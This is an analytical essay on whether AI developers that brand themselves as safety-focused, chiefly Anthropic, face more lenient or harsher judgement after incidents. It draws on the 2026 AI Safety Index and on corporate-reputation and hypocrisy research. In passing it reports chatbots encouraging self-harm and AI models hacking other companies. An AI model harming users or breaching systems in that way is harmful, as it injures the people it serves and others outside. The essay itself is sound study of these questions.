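# Whether safety branding brings AI developers leniency or a hypocrisy penalty after incidents

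## What safety branding is and which AI developers practise it

Safety branding is an AI developer's practice of telling the public that it is more careful than its rivals. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, does this most openly, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others make softer versions of the claim. When one of these companies has an accident or a scandal, people might assume good intent because of its reputation for care and judge it leniently. Or they might judge it more harshly than a competitor, because it broke a promise that the competitor never made. It is still unclear which reaction occurs, and among whom, and most of the evidence comes from cases that differ in several ways at once.

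*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the company accidentally released the code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool. Days earlier, Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Mythos, and its cybersecurity risks. A spokesperson blamed the code leak on human error and said that it exposed no sensitive customer data, according to a news brief on the page of The Information's *Anthropic's Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It's Also a Budget Buster*.

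Any software company could have made the same two mistakes, but TechCrunch's article, which survives as poweredbyai.app's *Anthropic is having a month* (2026), began with Anthropic's public identity as "the careful AI company" before mentioning the box that somebody had forgotten to check. The tone is wry, though the same paragraph credits Anthropic with detailed risk research and some of the best researchers in the field. The article could be a jab that a less earnest company would have escaped, or mild criticism from a writer who basically trusts the firm. It can't settle whether Anthropic was penalised for its safety branding, because nobody knows how TechCrunch would have covered the same leak at a company without that reputation.

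### The terms

A developer practises safety branding when it publicly claims to be more careful than its rivals in order to win customers, staff, investors or political trust. Its safety reputation is what a given audience believes about how careful it is. That belief may differ from both the developer's claims and its conduct, and a company can have different reputations with different audiences.

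An incident is an event in which a model, product or company decision causes harm or public controversy, such as a careless leak or a chatbot harming a user.

Leniency is a milder reaction than a comparable developer without the safety reputation would get for a comparable incident. The hypocrisy penalty is the extra blame or loss a firm suffers because the failure contradicts its own claims. A harsh reaction to a safety-branded firm is therefore no evidence of a hypocrisy penalty if a rival would have met the same reaction. Both effects can occur at once, with some people forgiving the firm and others feeling cheated, and a comparison between two firms then gives only the net result. A net result of zero could mean that reputation has no effect or that two large effects cancel out.

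### Claims, beliefs and ratings

Commentators on AI companies often conflate what a firm claims, what audiences believe and what outside raters find.

Anthropic openly compares itself with other developers. In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, it calls itself "safety-first", says it wants to set the industry's bar and drive others to follow, and adds that "the market agrees". Its *Transparency Hub* collects the many documents behind this branding, including a voluntary 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy that ties safeguards to how capable a model is, a separate framework for complying with the law, and risk reports every three to six months.

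OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promises safety without mentioning other developers. On its page for the general public, *Safety at every step*, the company says it is making AI "safe for everyone". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says its people build AI "safely and responsibly".

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has said less about safety. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would need to be "rigorous about mitigating these risks", and TechRepublic's *Mark Zuckerberg* noted how little space the letter gave to safety. His letter of August 2026 went further, with Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reporting a promise that an independent board would have the power to approve safety criteria for model releases. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quoted him calling "balance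 of power" the foundation of safety. The balance-of-power claim is a different sort of safety claim because it locates the danger in a few organisations holding too much power, and a firm can make it without claiming to test its models better than its rivals do.

xAI, which also uses the name SpaceXAI, mentions "rigorous safety and security" in the mission statement that opens xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). Its pitch to users is another matter: SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* presents the chatbot Grok as a product that maximises truth and objectivity. Character.AI sells conversation and role-play with invented characters, and entertainment is the main attraction.

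Read strictly, the definition fits Anthropic best. OpenAI and Google DeepMind practise a weaker form of safety branding, and Meta and xAI use safety as a supporting claim.

Some audiences question these descriptions. In *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, Stan (2026) called Anthropic the industry's "self-appointed" safety leader, both granting the claim and mocking it. TechRepublic judged that Meta's reputation on privacy and security had "not been stellar". These are the views of technology journalists, who follow the companies for a living, and customers or voters may have quite different views or none.

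The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies, is the most complete source for the outside rating. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published it in July. The table shows its grades alongside the companies' claims and a sample of opinion.

| Developer | Its own words | What one audience thinks | Index grade and score |
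|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "safety-first company" | TechCrunch: "the careful AI company" | C+, 2.66 |
| OpenAI | making AI "safe for everyone" | Index reviewers: shifting positions on safety laws | C, 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | "safely and responsibly" | Index reviewers: its leader's warnings don't match Google's conduct on policy | C, 2.01 |
| Meta | "rigorous about mitigating these risks" | TechRepublic: weak reputation on privacy and security | D+, 1.32 |
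| xAI | "rigorous safety and security" | Index reviewers: reports of Grok producing sexual images of minors | F, 0.65 |
| Character.AI | Mainly sells entertainment | Plaintiffs: its chatbots led to deaths and self-harm | No grade |

For OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, the audience in the third column is the same panel that gave the grades, so those two columns overlap.

### How the index works

The institute gathered public material up to June 3, 2026, and sent a survey to all nine companies, five of which answered. For the first time, xAI did not answer. Staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of very powerful systems), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains within their expertise. They graded against an absolute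 standard and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

The letters follow the American grade-point scale, on which a C+ is 2.3 and a B- is 2.7, and the published results appear to be rounded down. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. One line of the full text gives OpenAI a C+, but the scorecard gives it a C. A single letter's difference near the top therefore means little, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI, two full grade points, is large enough to be meaningful.

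The Future of Life Institute's grades are an imperfect check on branding, because a company earns part of its grade by doing something very close to safety branding. The institute relies mainly on what companies publish, can't verify individual company claims, and admits that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Ten of its 37 indicators fall under information sharing, and one of those measures how openly a firm's leaders talk about catastrophic risk. This probably flatters Anthropic, whose best mark is a B+ in information sharing, but it doesn't explain the whole ranking. In current harms, where the experts looked at benchmark results, privacy, military work and the record of real incidents, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D- and xAI an F.

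The raters also have their own position on AI safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its worries. The French developer Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises firms that publish their models for others to adapt. The institute writes in its two-page summary that it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies, so it is trying to influence companies' reputations as well as providing evidence about them.

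eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advised business readers to treat the grades as a benchmark of how vendors govern themselves, not as evidence of how a model will behave in a given deployment, which seems right. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, was less careful. The article turned Anthropic's first place into the statement that experts consider it the safest AI company in the world, then contrasted that statement with press reports linking its technology to a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. The panel had only given Anthropic a C+, and had itself criticised the company's military work. The article therefore judged Anthropic against a reputation derived from the rating, not from anything Anthropic had written.

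The episode also shows why it matters whether a safety claim is comparative or absolute. The index supports the claim that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, since the company led five of the six domains. It gives much less support to the claim that Anthropic is safe. In existential safety, the subject Anthropic's leaders warn about most, the company got a D+, the highest grade any company received in that domain. People who mistake the comparative claim for the absolute one will feel misled by incidents that the comparative claim never ruled out.

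### Why firms brand on safety

AI developers adopt safety branding partly for commercial reasons. Business customers want suppliers that won't embarrass them, and eWeek advised procurement teams to ask AI vendors for test results, incident procedures and explanations of any material change to their safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute's evidence on Meta quotes Alexandr Wang, who leads the company's AI work, as saying that people won't "hire us for the job" unless Meta builds personal AI systems responsibly.

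Recruits are a second audience. Anthropic's company page ends by inviting readers to join and help build "the future of safe AI", and Google DeepMind tells applicants it wants people who will "build AI responsibly". Governments are a third audience. OpenAI's *About our SID activities*, a statement on a European Union website about children's internet use, calls safety "core to how we build and deploy AI" and expresses support for the EU's Digital Services Act. Anthropic offers its Responsible Scaling Policy as a model for the whole industry, and wider adoption would benefit Anthropic because it already complies with the policy.

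Sceptics see this list as advertising, and they give safety claims even less weight when outsiders cannot check them. One of the index's reviewers described the "safety-washing" critique, which is that companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, calls warnings about extreme risk "distraction tactics", which he thinks large companies use to get regulations that lock out smaller competitors, of which Mistral is one. Sceptics can also point to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who urged the US Senate in 2023 to license AI developers but by 2025 was telling lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". The four best-placed firms have all weakened earlier pledges to pause.

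On a sympathetic reading, safety branding reflects real concern. Altman wrote about why people should fear machine intelligence in 2015, years before he had ChatGPT to sell. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at roughly 25 percent, which is hard to explain if the aim is only to reassure customers. Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model. On this view, selling products can help promote safety, because rivals have to copy a careful firm if buyers reward care, and a firm that wants to influence the others must sell enough to stay competitive. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and that more than half now take part, although there was once almost no interest.

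A firm would use the same slogans under either reading. The difference would show in what it does when caution hurts its business, and the evidence on that is mixed even within single companies. A leader's sincerity is a poor guide to how a firm will act. Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and was still warning a courtroom about it in 2026, yet reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his own company, xAI. How an audience treats a firm after an incident depends on which reading it believes at the time.

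### What a fair comparison needs

Leniency and the hypocrisy penalty are both defined relative to how people would have reacted to the same incident at a firm without a reputation for safety. Nobody can observe that reaction, so the practical substitute is an incident at another firm, which must be a close match.

The incidents being compared should be of the same kind and similar severity. A leak that exposes no sensitive customer data can't be compared with a lawsuit over a teenager's death. The incidents should also be close together in time. Wrongful-death suits against AI companies multiplied in the first half of 2026, so people who heard about a chatbot failure that spring had already heard of several others. Order matters even within one company, since the Claude Code leak made news partly because it was the second lapse in a week.

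The reactions being compared must also come from the same audience. A sarcastic headline about one firm and a regulator's fine for another aren't directly comparable, because journalists and regulators react to different things and have different powers.

Size also distorts comparisons between developers. Google DeepMind tells recruits that its models rapidly reach billions of users, and a product with that many users will produce more harm, lawsuits and coverage than a small one, whatever its maker has promised. Disclosure creates a similar distortion, because a company that often publishes reports on its own risks gives critics material that a less open company keeps private. For the lowest-ranked firms, for example, the index's reviewers found no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers and could not tell whether that reflected good conduct or missing information.

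Politics may be the hardest factor to separate from a hypocrisy penalty. In the six months that Stan describes, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the White House shut down access to its flagship models. Counting these actions as punishment for hypocrisy would require ruling out a simpler explanation, that they resulted from the company's open quarrel with the government over military use.

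A comparison also has to include accusations against firms with little safety branding. When Zuckerberg published the August letter, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute. He noted that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked what made Meta think that it or anyone else could stay in control. Meta had never marketed itself as especially careful. If critics quote every developer's assurances back at it after a failure, then doing so to Anthropic is not evidence of a special penalty. The evidence would have to be that they do it more often or more harshly to Anthropic than to other developers.

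## How a good reputation can soften blame

The case for leniency comes from research on corporate charity, where scholars often describe goodwill as a kind of insurance. On this view, people who notice a company doing good infer that it means well. When it later causes harm, they blame accident rather than character, and punish the company less than they would one they knew nothing about.

The tests of this idea come from other industries, mostly from listed companies that were sued, fined or hacked. The details of the theory therefore matter as much as the numbers, because those details show where the findings might not apply to AI developers.

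### Godfrey's argument

In *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, Godfrey (2005), a management scholar at Brigham Young University, argued that even a company that cares only about profit has a reason to give money away, because "good deeds earn chits". Giving builds what he called moral capital, a stock of favourable beliefs about the company's character. Moral capital protects things such as customers' loyalty, employees' commitment and regulators' sense that the company is legitimate. Insurers won't cover losses of this kind because nobody can measure them well and because companies often cause them on purpose, for instance by closing a plant.

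A company's gift earns moral capital only if observers share the value behind it and think the company is sincere. If they suspect the company is only trying to win favor, they think worse of it than before. AT&T failed with both sides of the abortion debate. It had long donated to Planned Parenthood, which angered opponents of abortion, and in 1990 it stopped under pressure from them. Supporters of abortion rights then had reason to think AT&T had never been sincere, and opponents had little reason to believe in a change of heart they had forced.

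Godfrey then borrowed from criminal law, which generally requires both a harmful act and a guilty mind, which can mean intent, knowledge of the harm, negligence or recklessness. Outsiders can't see a company's state of mind, so they guess, and Godfrey thought they use its past good conduct as character evidence. He pointed to the US sentencing guidelines for companies, under which courts consider whether the offender repaired the damage, ran a serious compliance programme, came forward voluntarily and had offended before. If the public reasons in roughly this way, a company with moral capital loses less trust after a failure and faces fewer or milder fines, lawsuits and boycotts.

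This character evidence should count most when other signs of a company's character are unclear, for example where the law is undeveloped or people disagree about the ethics. It should count least when the company's other behaviour contradicts it, and it may then backfire because people will see the good deeds as hypocrisy. Godfrey thought no record of giving could have saved Enron or its auditor, Arthur Andersen. His borderline case was Unocal, an oil company that critics accused of complicity in repression around a gas pipeline in Burma. Unocal denied the accusation and pointed to the schools and health care it had paid for in the region. Godfrey left open whether anyone found this convincing.

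On this account, a good reputation seems likely to soften blame for AI developers, because the law is still unsettled and even professional raters struggle to tell bad practice from poor disclosure.

Godfrey also worked out how much a company should spend on good works. Suppose it has safe assets worth A and goodwill worth L, which it will lose with probability α. Its expected wealth is then A + (1 − α)L. If it spends p on good works and they protect the goodwill completely, it has A + L − p for certain. Good works are therefore worth paying for up to p = αL, the value of the goodwill multiplied by the chance of losing it. A developer with $10 billion of goodwill and a 5 percent chance of a ruinous scandal could justify spending up to $500 million. But the formula assumes that good works protect goodwill completely and don't change the chance of a scandal. Later evidence casts doubt on both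 assumptions.

### The test on legal and regulatory trouble

Godfrey's 2005 article was purely theoretical. Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) tested his theory in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, using 178 negative legal or regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. They used an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected without the news. The gap is investors' estimate of what the news will cost. If reputational insurance works, the gap should be smaller at companies with a record of social responsibility.

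It was smaller, but only for one kind of responsibility. Activities aimed at society at large, or at groups that don't trade with the company ("institutional" activities), gave "insurance-like" protection, while those that benefit trading partners such as customers and suppliers ("technical" activities) gave none. This fits the theory, since a company has selfish reasons to treat its customers well and outsiders learn little about its character when it does.

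Share prices are an indirect measure of blame, though. They could fall less because investors expect the public to be forgiving, or because companies that can afford generous programmes can also afford a fine. The companies also chose their own level of responsibility, so well-run ones may have had both better responsibility records and better prospects after a lawsuit.

### Data breaches

Among events that researchers have studied in large numbers, data breaches are the closest precedent for AI incidents. In both, a technical system fails, people outside the company may be harmed, and it is hard to tell how careful the company had been.

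In *Hacking Global Reputations*, Akey, Lewellen and Liskovich followed share prices for 30 days after companies disclosed a breach. Share prices fell less at companies with a stronger prior record of social responsibility. That record softened only the market's first reaction, and breaches were still depressing share returns and price-earnings ratios at least four years later.

The project then turned to how companies repair a damaged reputation. In *Hacking Corporate Reputations*, Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024) studied 287 breaches from 1999 to 2015 and 2,700 other damaging news events, and explicitly contrasted their work with studies of insurance. In the published version (2026), they estimated that share value fell by 1 to 1.5 percent after either kind of event, and found that companies gave more to charity for the next four years, by as much as $1.85 million a year. The evidence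 on damage and repair is therefore firmer than the early result on insurance. It also gives some support to a cynical reading, because charity that increases right after a scandal can look like an attempt to repair a reputation.

Bamiatzi, Dowling and colleagues (2023) test this more directly in *Are the good spared*. They followed 638 companies from 2005 to 2014, including 230 that suffered a breach, and measured profit as a share of assets in the following year. Their responsibility score subtracts a company's recorded "concerns" from its "strengths" in six areas: community, diversity, employee relations, environment, human rights and product.

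In the main estimates, a company with a responsibility score of zero lost about 2.5 percentage points of return on assets after a breach, a large drop given that the average return was 5.8 percent. Each extra point of responsibility reduced the loss by 0.3 percentage points. An average company, with a score of about 1.5, still lost around 2 points, while one with a score of 6, near the top of the range, lost only 0.7. Both the loss and the protection were concentrated in industries that serve consumers.

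The direction of this result is more believable than its size. When the authors added corporate governance to the score, the basic damage shrank to about 1 percentage point, but the protection stayed at 0.3 per point of the score. If these estimates were right, a very responsible company would profit from being hacked, which is absurd. The protective effect also barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance.

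A bigger problem with applying these results to AI is that Akey and his co-authors chose breaches precisely because they usually reveal nothing about the product. For example, when a disgruntled employee exposed staff records at Coca-Cola in 2014, customers had no reason to think the drink had changed. The two Anthropic leaks of March 2026 are fairly similar, as neither concerned how Claude behaves. But when a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself, the product itself has failed, and the breach studies provide little evidence on whether goodwill survives that.

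### The backlash experiment

These studies all compare companies that differ in many ways besides their reputation. An experiment avoids this problem because researchers can vary reputation and hold everything else fixed. In *Reputation as Insurance*, Arroyos-Calvera and Powdthavee (2022) asked people to judge how fair a company's pricing decisions were. They varied the company's reputation for social responsibility and also looked at its leader's reputation for things other than business skill.

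When a company raised prices to profit from a jump in demand, people judged it less harshly if it had a good reputation, but no more harshly if it had a bad one. When the company raised prices to protect itself against losses, people found the increase more unfair if they already thought badly of the company.

The result supports the insurance theory but also complicates it a little. If goodwill softens judgments even of profiteering, which is deliberate and selfish, people may go easy on a company without believing it made an honest mistake. They might simply feel that it has earned some leniency.

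The asymmetry also matters when comparing AI developers. If the public treated Anthropic more gently than xAI after the same clear misdeed, the experiment suggests that Anthropic's reputation would be reducing the blame it gets, rather than xAI's reputation increasing the blame it gets. After a more excusable act, xAI's reputation could instead be increasing its blame. Still, the experiment may not carry over to AI incidents that hurt people, because a price rise injures nobody, or to a public that hasn't just been told about the company's reputation, as the participants had.

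### Do AI developers meet the conditions?

People show the kind of leniency Godfrey described only if they know the company's record, trust its motives, can see the failure as an accident and haven't seen it happen before. AI developers meet these conditions unevenly.

Godfrey advised companies to disclose good works as they happen, because it is too late to start building moral capital once a crisis has begun. Anthropic has followed this advice more thoroughly than most, with its published policies and regular risk reports. Procurement officers and government officials may have read some of these, but few people who use a chatbot for homework will have. This is unfortunate for developers, since Bamiatzi and colleagues found that a good reputation gave protection in consumer industries, where the general public is the most important audience.

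It is harder to convince people that a developer's motives are good. Safety branding has obvious commercial uses, and on Godfrey's theory a good deed that looks like a bid for favour is worse than none. Mistral's chief executive already dismisses the larger companies' warnings as commercially motivated. Costly acts should persuade people more than statements do, and giving up a Pentagon contract was costly for Anthropic. But Godfrey also recommended consistency, and praised the retailer Target for fixing its giving at 5 percent of profits, which makes it hard to accuse the company of opportunism. The leading AI developers have instead weakened their pledges to pause. They may have had good reasons, but a promise that a company weakens as competition grows doesn't look like a fixed part of its character.

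A reputation for good works can also attract trouble. Angst found, according to the Mendoza School of Business at the University of Notre Dame, that companies with strong records in areas peripheral to their business, such as philanthropy and recycling, were more likely to suffer a data breach. Markedly irresponsible companies ran no extra risk. Perhaps some hackers see peripheral good works as a cover for bad conduct elsewhere. By contrast, Zhu, Tuo and colleagues (2024) propose that responsibility makes breaches both rarer and less harmful.

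Bamiatzi and colleagues point out that research on oil spills is similarly divided. Luo and colleagues (2013) found that the press was more likely to report accidents at greener companies, and covered them no more gently. Luo and colleagues (2018) found that corporate philanthropy softened the consequences of a spill. Both findings could be right if a good reputation brings more bad stories but reduces the damage from each. Godfrey's formula would then overstate what the reputation is worth, because it leaves out the extra stories. People who enjoy breaking chatbots may well be more tempted to target one marketed as safe.

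Whether an AI failure can pass for an accident depends on what failed. Most people have left a file in the wrong folder and can imagine an engineer doing it. A model that gives dangerous advice is harder to excuse, because the company trained it, tested it and decided to release it. It is harder still to excuse if the company described the danger in advance, as safety-branded companies often do. Knowledge of the harm is one element of a guilty mind, and a risk report is a dated record of what the company knew. But the report is also evidence of candour and a serious compliance programme, which count in a company's favour under the sentencing guidelines. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the company acted on the risks it listed.

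A company may not need the excuse of an accident. Kuipers and Schonheit studied how companies communicate after hacks and found that those that admitted responsibility fared better, even though people initially regard a hacked company as a victim. Detailed explanations to consumers also helped. Together with the pricing experiment, this suggests that the theory overstates how much innocence matters.

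Repetition is the biggest problem for AI developers. Bamiatzi and her co-authors counted only each company's first breach, so their result does not cover later ones. An oil company rarely has the same spill twice, but a flaw in a model can recur in thousands of conversations until the developer fixes it, and any user can reproduce it and post the result. Ordinary lapses repeat too, and "human error" is a less reassuring explanation the second time. Anthropic's two leaks came within days of each other.

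### Generosity or product quality

All of this assumes that safety work counts as a good deed. Godfrey built his theory on philanthropy, which he defined as a transfer that brings the giver nothing specific in return. When BYU, his university, publicised the article, it used an example that clearly fits this definition, Google's decision to set aside $265 million from its stock offering for charity. Godfrey thought the same logic would cover other voluntary acts, as long as the law didn't require them and they went beyond the company's dealings with its own trading partners.

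Much safety work fails this test. A business that pays for an AI model expects it not to leak data or make things up, just as a driver expects the brakes to work. Anthropic's promise of "AI systems you can rely on" addresses that expectation, and its remark that "the market agrees" presents safety as a reason to buy. Such safety work is what the 2009 study calls technical activity, which gave no protection.

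Other safety work looks more like a gift. A developer may publish research that its rivals can use, or test for dangers that would mostly fall on people who never bought its product. Godfrey's rule of thumb for borderline cases was to ask how much the giver gets back and whether others could have had the same benefit. A utility that sponsors an orchestra and is named in the programme is still a donor, because the benefit is small and open to all sponsors, whereas a company that pays for a sports arena in return for exclusive naming rights is a customer. By this rule, a testing method that competitors are free to copy is a gift, but a safer model that the developer sells at a premium isn't. The answer can also change over time. Anthropic's scaling policy was voluntary when the company adopted it in 2023, but as the law comes to require similar frameworks, following one will look more like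 compliance.

Unlike a donation to a food bank, even the public-spirited part of a developer's safety work is open to the objection that the developer is helping to create the danger it is reducing. To someone who thinks AI companies are the source of the risk, safety research is the least a developer can do, like fitting a filter to a factory chimney. Someone who believes that powerful AI will arrive whatever any one company does can see the same research as real generosity. People's view of the industry may therefore decide how much credit they give a developer before they have looked at anything it has done.

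The line between gifts and good business may also be less sharp than the 2009 study implies. The score that Bamiatzi and her co-authors used combines product conduct and employee relations with community work, and it still predicted some protection. Ordinary good conduct may have contributed to that protection, or the community work may have provided all of it, and a single score can't show which. If the 2009 distinction holds for AI, leniency would come mainly from people who value developers' contribution to society, such as researchers and policy specialists. Paying customers would be less forgiving, because they see safety as part of what they bought.

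## How a broken promise can increase blame

The safety claims that earn a developer goodwill can also count against it when it fails. When a developer says it is more careful than its rivals, people who believe it expect fewer failures and trust it more. A failure then contradicts the claim, but the cause could be bad luck or a lack of skill. The extra blame, or hypocrisy penalty, comes when people also conclude that the developer never meant what it said and used the claim to gain trust it didn't deserve.

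People don't always see a broken promise as hypocrisy. *From inconsistency to hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) reviewed when saying one thing and doing another invites condemnation, and linked harsh judgments to a belief that the speaker acted in bad faith. *Corporate Social (Ir) responsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy* (Chen, Hang and colleagues, 2020) included bad faith in its definition of hypocrisy. After the two Anthropic leaks of March 2026, for example, one person could think the company was overstretched, which contradicts its claim to be careful but doesn't make the claim a lie. Another could decide that the claim was always marketing, and only this person would be accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy in the strict sense that requires bad faith.

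### False signals and admissions

Psychological research on hypocrisy is mostly about individuals. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argued in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites because condemning a misdeed implies that the speaker doesn't commit it. In their first study, people who condemned bad behaviour came across as more moral. The study had 619 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. A second study found that condemning bad behaviour was more convincing than directly claiming to behave well.

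The third study compared hypocrites with plain liars. In one of its stories, Becky hears that an acquaintance downloads music illegally, and soon afterwards she does it too. Some participants read that Becky had called it morally wrong, others that she had denied doing it, and others read nothing about her reply. On a combined measure of traits such as honesty and likeability, the wrongdoers who had said nothing averaged 44.8, the liars 36.2 and the hypocrites 32.1. Making a false claim therefore accounted for most of the drop, and condemning other people added a smaller amount.

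AI developers make both kinds of claim. Google DeepMind says it builds AI "safely and responsibly," which describes its own conduct, while Anthropic says it wants to set the industry's bar, which implies that others fall below it. If people judge companies as they judge Becky, the comparative claim is slightly riskier, but once a failure becomes known, either claim is worse for the company than having said nothing.

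In these experiments, participants didn't think badly of "honest" hypocrites, who condemned a misdeed but admitted to committing it themselves. Hypocrites who admitted to an unrelated misdeed got no such benefit. An admission seems to work by correcting the false impression that the speaker doesn't do what they condemn, so it has to concern the same behaviour, and it probably has to come before people have relied on that impression. A developer that says at release that its model sometimes ignores instructions is in roughly the position of the honest hypocrite. If it says so only after a reporter calls, it has already benefited from people believing the model was more reliable. A frank account of a data leak also won't help it with complaints about a dangerous chatbot.

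A developer that discloses every flaw may still look hypocritical. In *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, O'Connor, Effron and Lucas discuss a rival theory, under which people see hypocrisy when someone enjoys moral benefits they don't deserve. On that view, the problem would be that the developer still has the customers and political influence of a safe company.

People can also punish honesty about one's standards. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (2023) describes six studies, with 3,545 participants in total, in which speakers who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and behaved accordingly, faced a greater social penalty than hypocrites who said it never is. People evidently respond differently to an admitted lapse than to an admitted flexible rule. A developer that promises to pause dangerous work "unless competitors carry on" may be more truthful than one that promises to pause unconditionally,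 and may be less popular for it until someone tests the promise.

### Promises before and after the failure

Experiments on companies also suggest that timing matters. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) varied whether a company's responsible statements came before or after conduct that contradicted them. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, people saw more hypocrisy when the statements came first. A statement made afterwards may look opportunistic, but it comes too late to have raised expectations that the conduct could disappoint.

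This finding is unfavorable for safety-branded developers, which have nearly always made their claims before an incident. The order is more favorable for a rival that announces safeguards after a scandal. However, the finding only compares early statements with late ones. It doesn't show that an early promise is worse than no promise, as a hypocrisy penalty would require.

### When a good record protects

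Chen and colleagues come closer to making that comparison, and their results favour the insurance theory. They ran four online experiments in the United States and Britain. After they excluded about a third of their recruits for failing attention checks, the experiments had 100, 190, 325 and 576 participants.

In the second experiment, some participants read that an invented retailer was a leader in reducing rural youth unemployment and gave £2 million a year whatever its profits. Others read about a retailer that gave much less, and nothing in some bad years. A control group read nothing about the retailer's record. Everyone then did 20 sums, which were meant to disguise the study's purpose. Afterward, they learned that the bird population of a wetland had fallen by 55 percent and that university researchers blamed the retailer's new store. On a seven-point scale of hypocrisy, participants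 rated the retailer 3.76 when its record was strong, 4.50 when it was weak and 4.13 when they had read nothing about its record.

The strong record worked by making the company seem warm, meaning kind and generous. People who saw it as warm were more likely to believe its good works were sincere, and those who believed this saw less hypocrisy. Seeming competent had no such effect. That may matter for AI developers, because much safety branding is about competence. The phrase "AI systems you can rely on" is about Anthropic's competence, while giving up a Pentagon contract on principle suggests something about its motives.

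People in the control group had not read about any good works, yet they still rated the retailer as moderately hypocritical. The scale includes items such as whether the company keeps its promises, and people who disapprove of a company may mark it down on every item. The hypocrisy scores therefore probably reflect some general disapproval.

### Domain match

Under both theories, it matters what the company had been good at. Effron and Monin (2010) found that people excused a wrongdoer whose good record was in a different area of life, but not one whose good record was in the same area. A politician who fights corruption contradicts himself more directly by taking a bribe than by driving drunk.

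Chen and colleagues tested this idea on companies in their third experiment. A retailer closed a shop and found new jobs for most of its senior staff, but gave its young workers no such help. Its earlier good works had concerned either youth unemployment or birds. A strong record gave the company less protection when it concerned youth unemployment, the area where the company had now failed.

The size of this difference is hard to judge because the published averages are inconsistent. The two groups that read about a weak record have average hypocrisy scores of 5.79 and 5.71, but the combined figure for weak records is 4.42. The fourth experiment used company scorecards instead of stories and gave clearer figures. A good record lowered perceived hypocrisy by 0.39 standardised units when the failure was in a different domain and by 0.30 when it was in the same one. The difference between these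 two reductions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Even in the same domain, a good record helped. These experiments suggest that it offers less protection when the failure is in that domain, but they don't show that it increases blame. Janney and Gove (2011), however, found that share prices reacted more negatively to failures in an area where the company had a record of responsible behavior, so the effect may be larger outside the laboratory.

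### When the news contradicts the company

The best experimental evidence for a penalty is in *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* (Lewin and Warren, 2024). The paper reports six studies of what happens when a company's account of its own corporate social responsibility (CSR) conflicts with press reports.

In their first study, 338 people at an American university compared two situations. In one, a company published a glowing report while a magazine reported a decline in the same areas. In the other, both the company and the magazine reported the decline. Participants preferred the company that admitted the bad news, averaging 5.01 on a scale where 4 meant no preference. Many explained that this company at least wasn't lying.

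In the second study, 300 Americans read part of a sustainability report by Caterpillar, which makes construction equipment. Some also read a news article about the company's spending on lobbying and political contributions, mainly to block action on climate change. Those who read the article rated the company 5.27 out of 7 for hypocrisy, compared with 3.03 among the others. But the others had read no bad news about the company, so the gap combines the effect of the lobbying itself with the effect of its contradicting the report.

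The third study varied whether an invented company's report was good or bad and whether *Forbes* praised the company, criticised it or was absent. Among the 185 people with usable answers, perceived hypocrisy was 4.34 when the sources conflicted and 3.81 when they didn't. That gap is about a quarter of the one in the Caterpillar study. It isn't a clean measure of the effect of contradiction, because some people in the group without conflicting sources had read only good news. Two further studies, with 107 and 156 participants, linked perceived hypocrisy to moral outrage and to less interest in buying from the company, investing in it or working there.

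The sixth study is the most relevant to safety branding because it varied the company's reputation. The researchers told 450 people, mostly in Britain, either that Clorox had ranked as excellent for ethics and citizenship in a national poll or that Monsanto had ranked as very poor. Everyone saw graphs showing that the company's social performance was improving. Two-thirds then read that *Forbes* had named it one of America's most irresponsible companies, either for lobbying against carbon rules or for making no progress on its own goals.

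The bad news raised perceived hypocrisy by about 1.3 points for Clorox, which had the better reputation, and by only 0.5 to 0.6 for Monsanto. Lewin and Warren had expected a good reputation to soften the reaction. Whether the company had lobbied against its stated values or merely missed its targets made no significant difference. If that holds for AI, a developer that tries to meet a safety commitment and fails may seem as hypocritical as one that privately works against safety rules.

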